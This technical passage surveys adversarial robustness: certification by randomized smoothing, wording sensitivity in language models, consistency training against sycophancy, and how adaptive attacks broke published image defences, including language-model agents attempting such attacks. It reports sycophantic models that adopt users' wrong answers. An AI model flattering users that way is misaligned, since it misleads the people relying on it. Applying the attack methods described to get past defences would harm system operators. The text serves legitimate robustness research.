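If the network's decision boundary is flat, the winning class still gets 91% of the votes after a change of size 0.5, and its share falls to 50% at 1.16. Any other network with the same original vote share keeps at least as many votes. A radius larger than 1.16 can't be certified from the vote shares alone, because the network might have a flat boundary.

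Ford and colleagues used this formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Here it gives a guarantee because it applies to the vote rather than the network. The network in the panda example had an error at a distance of 0.024, but such an error doesn't change the result of the vote if it takes up only a tiny part of the noisy cloud.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a deep network, so testers estimate it by sampling and use a cautious lower limit. At $\sigma=0.5$, if 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies are labelled "cat", the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is about 1.15, instead of the 1.16 that $p=0.99$ would give. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all copies agree, the radius is only 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000.

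Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RRISE* that running 100,000 copies of an ImageNet picture takes about 110 seconds on an older graphics processor, or more than 1,500 hours for the 50,000 validation pictures. They train a second network to predict the result of the vote from the clean picture in a single pass, then subtract a safety margin that they measure once on separate data. On the image benchmarks they tested, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 points of that from sampling with a fixed number of copies. The time saved makes up for the training time after about 100,000 pictures.

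However, the shortcut weakens the guarantee. The margin holds with high probability for a picture drawn at random from the same source as the calibration data, but an attacker's picture is not drawn that way. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also replaces sampling with an estimate that needs less computation. The guarantee for this estimate holds on average over inputs, whereas a classical certificate gives each certified input its own guarantee.

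### The network inside the vote

The vote works only if the network classifies noisy copies well. Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ on a scale from 0 to 1 almost hides a small picture, and a network with standard training fails on it. Developers therefore train the network on noisy copies at the same $\sigma$. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), existing methods for speeding up certification still depend on such training. Alternatively, a denoising program can clean up each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. Ready-made diffusion models denoise well enough to have set records for certified accuracy at small radii.

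The choice of $\sigma$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and radius. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show how steep it is.

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Less noise keeps more detail but limits the radius, so no single $\sigma$ does well at both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses $\sigma$ separately for each picture. An attacker might then try to change the noise level instead of the label, so a separate vote protects that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two votes' radii. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was between 15.6% and 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary the noise. Answering takes about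 60% more computation than with ordinary smoothing.

### Networks with a limited slope

A third approach limits how fast the network's scores can change. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Suppose the constant of every score is 1 for ℓ∞ changes, and the correct label leads by 0.1. An attacker can lower the correct label's score and raise another's, but each score moves by at most the size of the input change, so closing the gap takes a change of at least 0.05. The budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, which is smaller, so a single pass through the network is enough to certify the picture.

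This calculation is useless for ordinary networks. The simplest limit for a whole network is the product of its layers' limits, so seven layers with a constant of 3 each give 2,187. The correct label would then need a lead of 137. Developers therefore build networks in which no layer can enlarge a change. For example, a weighted sum has a constant of at most 1 for ℓ∞ changes if the sizes of its weights sum to at most 1.

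SortNet, a specialised design of this kind, still has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison, at 40.39%, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. At 2/255 it falls far behind, with 56.94% certified and 67.72% clean accuracy. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at 8/255 and suggests training Lipschitz networks with a teacher too. For ℓ2 changes, Lipschitz networks are competitive with smoothing. They can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they allow fewer network designs and often certify smaller radii.

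### What a certificate is worth

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate measures the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different answer, but a user in the field doesn't know whether the current answer is right. If an attacker has already moved a picture well into the wrong class, the altered picture can also have a certificate.

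Certificates can also help attackers. An attacker who can see the certified radius knows that no smaller change will work and can start by searching larger ones. One recommended safeguard is to show radii only to trusted users.

A certificate for one kind of change may also guarantee little about another. The ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 5.3 levels out of 255 on a CIFAR-10 picture, but only 0.8 levels on an ImageNet picture, which has 49 times as many values. Neither certificate covers a slight rotation. Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections.

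Their first objection is weaker when the attacker's budget is known. Suppose a picture arrives with a certified radius of 0.6 and nobody could have changed it by more than 0.5. The original lies within the certified radius, so the network would have given it the same answer. That answer may be wrong, but the attacker didn't cause the error. If the radius is 0.3, the certificate can't rule out that the attacker changed the network's answer. The certificate's value therefore depends on whether the budget really limits the attacker, which is plausible if the changes must be invisible but not if the attacker can put a sticker on an object.

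Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is still protection, and that a certificate holds against every attack inside its set. They consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal that current methods give a user. An operator could send uncertified pictures to a person, but this takes a lot of labour. With AD-CERT at 8/255, the network labels about 18% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly but cannot certify those labels, and the pictures it labels wrongly without a certificate would also need review.

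## Making language models less sensitive to how the input is worded

The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers. An edit that a reader barely notices can therefore change much of what the network receives. If a user types "libarary", the token for "library" may be replaced by several rarer ones, which shifts the position of every later token.

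Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, sort edits that keep the meaning into four groups:

- Word-level edits include typos, split or merged words and extra spaces.
- Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt.
- Added context puts a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation around the question.
- Paraphrase changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

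According to *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025), adding irrelevant sentences to a prompt can sharply raise error rates, especially in maths problems.

### Why text has no counterpart to 8/255

Limiting the number of changed characters is a poor way to limit the size of a text perturbation, because changing one character can turn a dose of 10 mg into 18 mg, while a faithful paraphrase can replace half the characters.

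Edit distance, the share of characters changed, is a poor guide to whether an edited text keeps its meaning. In *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 text edits, Tran (2026) had a judge model decide whether the original and edited texts in 313 pairs meant the same thing. The rank correlation between its verdicts and edit distance was −0.37. Larger edits changed the meaning somewhat more often, but the link is too weak to support a cutoff on edit distance. Similarity between embeddings of the whole texts correlated more strongly with the verdicts, at 0.57, but those embeddings come from another language model, which may also be sensitive to wording.

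Researchers therefore list the permitted edits and check each kind, but the pass rate depends on the criterion they use. Romanou and colleagues checked whether the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to reach it, and 99.8% of the checked cases passed. Tran used a judge to check whether the original and edited texts had the same meaning, and only 74% of word-level edits passed, compared with 100% of formatting and padding edits. Romanou and colleagues' criterion is closer to the definition of an input perturbation.

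Nobody can test every version of an input. If each word of a 20-word question can stay as it is or take one of ten typos, the question has about $7\times10^{20}$ versions. Most studies sample a few, so their results resemble corruption accuracy more than robust accuracy.

### What rewording costs

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Two were commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5, and six had open weights. The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost to the most harmful edit in each group, averaged over the six question sets.

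| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

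Word-level edits cost every model between 6.5 and 9.4 points, which supports Romanou and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models are about as sensitive as open ones. The padding column supports it less well. The two commercial models lost less than 2 points there, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6, the largest loss in the table. (Tran quotes a maximum of 12%, from an earlier version of the paper.)

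Paraphrases written by GPT-4o did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suspect that rewording by a language model may standardise the text and make it easier for other models. Paraphrases written by people could be harder.

Edits also compound. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45%.

A single edit to the prompt changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 with the original ranking, equivalent to only one or two swaps between neighbouring models (one swap gives 0.94). Padding with quotation marks or line breaks lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67, enough to make a ranking from a single prompt format unreliable.

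To separate hard questions from unstable answers, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of a model's results. If $p_i$ is the share of wordings under which the model answers question $i$ correctly, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_i(p_i)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term comes from differences in difficulty and the second from the wording. Suppose a model answers one question correctly under every wording, one under none, and two under half of them. Each term is then 0.125, so wording accounts for half of the variance. Most of the open models were near that figure, and wording accounted for more than a quarter of the variance for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each prompt ran only once and ordinary randomness in the answers counts as wording.

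As with images, average accuracy can hide this instability. In Tran's examples, replacing words with easily confused ones changed about fifty of each model's answers but barely affected its average accuracy.

Step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy more than stability. It reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under the worst word-level edits only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern for GPT-4o on 100 school maths problems. Reasoning raised its accuracy on clean text from 42% to 90%, but swapped letters lowered it to 70%.

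### Size and clean accuracy as guides

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, found no clear link between a language model's size and its robustness to changes in wording. They tested twelve open models of up to 14 billion parameters after altering 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. Typos made Phi-3.5-mini lose 10.6% of its accuracy on MMLU, and Phi-4, the largest model tested, lost 9.8% on a set of reasoning puzzles. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model held its score or improved on a harder version of MMLU. Kodavali and Singh suspect that the Phi models lost accuracy because their training text was largely synthetic and clean.

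Comparisons within one model family suggest more strongly that larger models are more robust. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a 10% typo rate lowered the small Gemma models' scores by 9.9% and the large ones' by 3.7%. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested two families on French text, where heavy keyboard typos lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points, and found smaller losses for the larger models in both. However, the larger models' stated probabilities were not reliably more robust. The models in *LANTERN* differ in generation and training data as well as size, which could easily hide a moderate benefit of size.

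Clean accuracy is a worse guide. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) had 41 small open models sort 500 voice-assistant commands into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm. They then added typos, removed punctuation, lowercased the text or swapped neighbouring words.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost to typos | Accuracy with typos |
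|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% |

The first model had the best clean accuracy, but typos wiped out its lead over the second. Another, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, lost 25.9 points. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Converting the text to lower case did not change any model's accuracy, probably because the commands were already in lower case. Ganesh and colleagues sampled the typos only once, so the size of the gap between the two Qwen models is uncertain.

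### Results on newer models

Few tests cover models from the second half of 2026, and those that do mostly measure something other than accuracy. *MAWILE* (2026) used language models to judge other models' answers and counted how often a harmless edit reversed the verdict. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most accurate of three judges, but its verdicts flipped about 12% of the time, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Luna and less than 3% for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. On two other datasets, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts flipped least often and Gemma's most often. Randomness does not explain these flips, since on one dataset Gemma changed 0.3% to 0.4% of its verdicts when it saw the same text twice, but 14% to 16% after harmless edits.

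*AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe a creature from another planet and scored how novel its structure was. GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.07 under the original wording and between 2.13 and 5.07 under five rewordings. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 under the original and between 3.80 and 6.57 under the rewordings. Claude scored higher under the original wording, but GPT-6 Astra scored higher under two of the rewordings. Each average rests on only ten responses, and the rewordings are not all equivalent, since "organism" may prompt stranger answers than "creature". Still, the results are a reason to test the newest models under several wordings before comparing them.

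### How the damage spreads through the layers

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced six kinds of edit through small models (four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5), using 300 passages of encyclopedia text. They measured the average loss per predicted token, which was 3.92 for GPT-2 on unedited text.

| Edit | Loss at a rate of 5% | Loss at a rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
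| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 |

Typos do the most damage at the low rate partly because their rate applies to characters rather than words. At 5%, about 23% of five-letter words contain at least one typo, whereas synonym replacement changes only one word in twenty.

Inside the network, Chan and colleagues compared each layer's activations on clean and edited text with centred kernel alignment:

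$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|a^\top\tilde a\|_F^2}{\|a^\top a\|_F\,\|\tilde a^\top\tilde a\|_F}$$

The matrices $a$ and $\tilde a$ hold the centred activations for the clean and edited inputs. A similarity of 1 means that the two sets of activations match apart from rotation and scale. Similarity generally fell as the edits became heavier. It was lowest for typos and other character changes, and stayed fairly high for shuffling, which keeps every token. Part of the drop under typos is an artefact, because typos change the number of tokens and the comparison then pairs positions that no longer correspond.

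The researchers used activation patching to find which parts of GPT-2 account for the higher loss on edited text. This method runs the model on the edited text but replaces the output of one attention head, a component that passes information between positions, with its output on the clean text. If the loss is 3.9 on clean text, 8.6 on edited text and 8.1 after patching, then patching that head removes 0.5 of the 4.7-point increase, or about 11%.

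The heads that recovered the most tended to be copying heads, which make a token more likely in the output when they attend to it. Across the 144 heads, the rank correlation between copying and recovered loss was 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffling, after allowing for each head's layer and strength. Copying heads may pass a wrong token on towards the output, but Chan and colleagues do not claim this as the cause, since heads with a large general influence could produce the same pattern.

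They also compared random token swaps with swaps chosen using the gradient at the same positions. At a swap rate of 5%, chosen swaps raised GPT-2's loss by 1.46 and random ones by 0.89, a ratio of 1.6. For a linear unit applied to a small photograph, the same ratio is about 55. Replacing a token is a large change, so random edits do a much larger share of the harm of chosen edits in text than in images. Training on random edits should therefore help relatively more for text than for images.

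### Training on altered text

Developers can train language models on altered copies of text, as they train image models on altered pictures. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) built four training sets, with edits in 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the instructions, and suggests that training on them may be a simple way to improve robustness. Some of the edits change an instruction's meaning as well as its wording, which goes beyond input perturbation.

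*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) separates the effects of different edits by fine-tuning 14 versions of each of six code models, one on the original data and the other 13 each on data with a single kind of edit. It then tests each version on clean data and on data with edits at the same level, such as character-level edits. This design can show which edits are worth training on, but not whether training on typos helps with paraphrases, a kind of transfer that was rare in image networks.

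*Brittlebench* suggests focusing on typos, spacing and padding. Paraphrases lower accuracy by a point or less for most of the models it tests, so making models less sensitive to the other three changes could recover much more accuracy.

### Changes in the embedding space

PGD cannot take small steps through text because tokens are discrete, but it can take them through the embeddings. SMART, a method from 2020, roughly applies the TRADES objective to embeddings instead of pixels. FreeLB, from the same year, takes several attack steps and trains on the gradients from all of them, much as "free" adversarial training does for images. R3F replaces the attack with random noise, which takes less computation.

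In embedding space, the size limit is precise again, but most points within it don't match any text a user can type, because a point near a word's embedding usually belongs to no word. Training within the limit protects against a swap to another word only if that word's embedding lies inside it. A typo that splits a word into several tokens changes the length of the input, so it always falls outside the limit. Embedding-space training may still make a model smoother in general, but only tests on real edits can show whether that helps.

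### Protecting the part of the answer that drifts most

Consistency losses usually compare whole outputs, so they can miss a change to a single drug name or figure in a summary. S²R², the method introduced in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares segments instead. It works with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains small extra matrices beside them.

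1. Run the model on the clean and the edited prompt, with the same reference answer.
2. Split the answer into segments at punctuation marks, and average the internal values over each segment.
3. Match the segments of the two runs so that the total difference between matched pairs is as small as possible.
4. Record how far each clean segment has drifted, $d_u$, and penalise the average drift plus a smooth version of the largest drift.

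For $U$ segments, the penalty is

$$\frac1U\sum_{u}d_u+\frac1\beta\log\sum_{u}e^{\beta d_u}$$

Suppose an answer has three segments and $\beta$ is 10. Drifts of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.50 have the same average as three drifts of 0.18, but this penalty is 0.68 for the first set and 0.47 for the second. Another term keeps the LoRA matrices small, because large ones can amplify the effect of an edit on the model's attention.

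Li and colleagues tested the method on summarising news and medical articles that had been altered by typos with deleted words, synonym swaps and paraphrasing. The table compares it with SMART. ROUGE-L measures the overlap with a reference summary. The change in meaning is 0 when the summaries mean the same thing, and higher values indicate a larger change.

| Model and data | ROUGE-L lost, SMART | ROUGE-L lost, S²R² | Change in meaning, SMART | Change in meaning, S²R² |
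|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| BART, XSum | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, PubMed | 12.4% | 7.5% | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Neither S²R² nor SMART does better on both measures in any row. The 0.1% figure seems to offset losses with gains, since the three losses alone average nearly 0.3%. On PubMed, a small T5 model preserved meaning much better with S²R², but typos cut its ROUGE-L by 32%, compared with 5% with SMART.

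The best result came from a transfer test, in which models trained on news were tested on medical articles. S²R² scored 0.19 on a combined measure of damage, and SMART scored 0.33. The comparison leaves out ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much either method improves on it.

### Teaching a model to ignore an irrelevant cue

Many language models agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong, which is called sycophancy. If a user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a question, a model may wrongly pick A even though it answers correctly without the remark. Consistency training treats the remark as an input perturbation and trains the model to answer as if it were absent. Stability training for images uses a similar idea.

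The Google DeepMind paper *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of consistency training. One of them, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on outputs. The model first answers the plain question and is then fine-tuned to give the same answer when the user adds a biasing remark, so no one has to write the target answers by hand.

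Activation consistency training, ACT, works on internal values. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{cue}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ holds the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ are the weights before training. The average covers only the tokens after the remark, which both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable. Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training. They copied the activations from the plain prompt into the run with the remark, and the share of cases in which Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%.

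Training used one group of question sets, and testing used MMLU. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested, and its accuracy on unaltered questions.

| Model | Avoids user's answer: before | BCT | ACT | MMLU: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
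| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The Gemma models gained 10 to 15 points, mostly without losing clean accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and its improvement with ACT was within the margin of error. BCT and ACT reach similar scores but change the model differently, since BCT moved the activations on the two prompts further apart. The training answers must come from the current model. When Irpan and colleagues used old answers from GPT-3.5, Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

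These tests only used remarks that pointed to a wrong answer. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) added remarks that pointed to the right one in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two newer methods. One matches attention patterns. The other, rate matching, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), rewards a model for choosing the suggested answer about as often with the remark as without it.

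All four made the models follow wrong suggestions less, but reduced the influence of correct suggestions by about as much, because a model can minimise the loss by ignoring every remark. This is a fault when the user's opinion is evidence, as a doctor's is about a diagnosis, but not when it is a bare guess. The training gives the model no way to distinguish the two.

The training's effect also depended on where the remark appeared. Gupta and colleagues placed every training remark before the question. When remarks came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Rate matching on Llama kept the most of its effect. After training, the models still used the attention heads that carry a remark's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the plain prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the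 remaining errors that the remarks caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

Consistency training also copies whatever the model does on the plain prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied it to models that were already sycophantic and found that they became more sycophantic, most clearly with ACT. Irpan and colleagues warn of the same risk and recommend training only on prompts where the model already behaves well.

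## Judging whether the immunisation worked and what it cost

When training ends, the developer knows the network's accuracy under the training attack, which is usually a short run of PGD. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a network can learn to defeat one attack and remain vulnerable to others. The developer still has to test the network against stronger attacks and against kinds of perturbation left out of training, and measure how much accuracy it has lost on unperturbed inputs.

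### Gradient masking and its signs

PGD works only if the input gradient points towards an error. Gradient masking is a defect that makes the gradient useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist close by. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three designs that cause it:

- The network contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding every colour value to one of a few levels.
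- The network uses randomness when it answers, so each gradient reflects only one random draw.
- The network runs a long loop, for example to clean up the picture, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on its way back through the loop.

Large scores can also mask gradients. Suppose the correct label's score is 12 higher than every other. Multiplying all scores by 10 doesn't change the predicted label, but the gap becomes 120 and the other labels get probabilities of about $10^{-52}$, which round to zero in single precision. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient entries were almost all zero for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

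Athalye and colleagues list five signs of the defect.

| Sign | Why a working attack would not produce it |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack causes more errors than a many-step attack | The extra steps should only help |
| Attacks copied from another network, or made without gradients, cause more errors than PGD on the network itself | PGD has more information to work with |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker could swap in a picture of another class |
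| Random sampling finds errors that PGD misses | PGD searches the same set with guidance |
| Accuracy stops falling as the budget grows | A larger set contains every change in the smaller one |

An evaluation is easy to check by giving the attacker an unlimited budget. If each pixel value can change by up to 128/255, the attacker can turn every CIFAR-10 picture the same flat grey, so no network's true accuracy under attack can exceed 10%. A higher measured score means the attack was too weak.

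Any of these signs is a reason to distrust the result, but their absence proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the list as a conclusive test, although some networks with masked gradients show none of the five signs.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed, without proofs, to resist an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. To attack a network that rounds colours, they ran the real network forwards, but calculated the gradient as if the rounding step passed the picture through unchanged. This works because the rounded picture looks much like the original. For networks with randomness, they averaged the gradient over many draws:

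$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here $t$ is the random alteration. If one draw distorts a gradient entry by ten times its true size, averaging 100 draws cuts the error to about the entry's true size.

These attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Four of the defences fell to 0% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, also among the nine, kept 47%, and they had already checked for all five signs in their own evaluation.

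An adaptive attack targets a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence tested it against an adaptive attack, but these tests could still overstate robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used well-known techniques to circumvent all thirteen defences they selected from three leading conferences. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence. Others maximised a loss that did not measure the attack's success, so even a perfect search could have failed. Several defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone.

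One of the thirteen defences replaces the ReLU with a rule that keeps only the few largest signals in a layer, which makes the output jump when the input changes slightly. Its reported accuracy under attack was 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues then lowered it to 7.4% by restarting one gradient-free attack 30 times.

### Defences broken since late 2024

A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" feeds one network several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with random noise added, and combines the predictions of many internal layers. It needed no adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, rebuilt it from the released code and attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures with perturbations of up to 8/255.

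| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, aimed at a copy that averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% |
| Best of this and a second adapted attack | 10.9% |

A simple test would have shown that the original evaluation was weak. The tester retrains only the network's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. An adequate attack finds nearly all of these examples, but the original evaluation's attack found only 60%.

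The attackers also made a mistake. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the near-zero accuracy they first reported to a bug. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured the limit of 8 levels from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so after 20 rounds a change could reach 160 levels. Fort, who co-invented the defence, measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of it under a correctly limited attack. Zhang and colleagues' corrected figure for the released version is 13.6%, compared with 47.9% under AutoAttack. They now save the attacked pictures, and a separate program checks the size of the changes and scores the pictures.

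*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) breaks a defence that exploits how AutoAttack searches. The defended CIFAR-10 network has twenty outputs, a real and a dummy one for each class, and an answer of "dummy cat" counts as "cat". Training teaches the network to classify attacked cats as "dummy cat". AutoAttack looks for any output it can raise above the real "cat" score, and the easiest is the dummy, which leaves the final answer correct. DAWA lowers both cat scores together. Accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under DAWA. For two other versions of the defence, it fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%.

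The 29.52% comes with a clean accuracy of 88.81%. Relative to Spratling's adversarially trained network, also a ResNet-18, the dummy classes apparently raised clean accuracy by 5 points but lowered robustness by 19 points, whereas the standard test had shown a gain in both.

Cleaning images with a diffusion model before classifying them has fared no better. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reviews evidence that this defence fails once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples enough of the randomness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes from the record as a whole that adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but scales poorly, does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation and lowers clean accuracy.

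Developers should no longer count on adaptive attacks being impossible to automate. Tramèr and colleagues held that they were, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether language-model agents could break published image defences on their own. According to Talluri, the best agent solved 75% of the simplified tasks but only 13% of those that used the researchers' real code. AI systems have since become much better at long programming tasks.

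### What AutoAttack's four parts do

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because testers kept choosing poor settings for PGD. It has no settings to tune and runs four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to turn into errors.

1. A version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best picture so far. It takes 100 steps.
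2. The same search runs with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, for 100 steps each.
3. An attack called FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches each of the nine labels, rather than the highest loss within the budget.
4. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's scores, up to 5,000 times per picture, so masked gradients do not stop it.

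The loss in the second attack is designed to withstand the rescaling trick. In its basic form, with $z_y$ the score of the correct label and $z_{\pi_1}\ge z_{\pi_2}\ge z_{\pi_3}$ the highest scores in order, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Scores of 12, 8 and 2, with the first label correct, give −4/10, or −0.4. Scores of 120, 80 and 20 give −0.4 as well.

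When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published networks, accuracy was lower than reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 points for 13 networks. They proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence and said it was not the ultimate one.

RobustBench ranks networks using AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of network that AutoAttack can't test reliably: those whose input gradient is generally zero, those that use randomness, and those that run an optimisation loop for each answer. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have run. For example, if 530 of 1,000 pictures survive the first three attacks and Square Attack fools the network on one more, the result of 52.9% can be accepted. If it fools the network on five more, the result is 52.5%, and the network needs testing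 with an adaptive attack because a gradient-free search has found errors that three gradient-based attacks missed. A separate column in the ranking gives the lowest accuracy found by any attack, and is the better one to read.

The dummy-class network broke none of the three rules, so a defence can follow RobustBench's rules and still get a misleading result. Neither tool covers changes outside the chosen size limit, and Croce and colleagues state that a good ranking does not guarantee safety in use.

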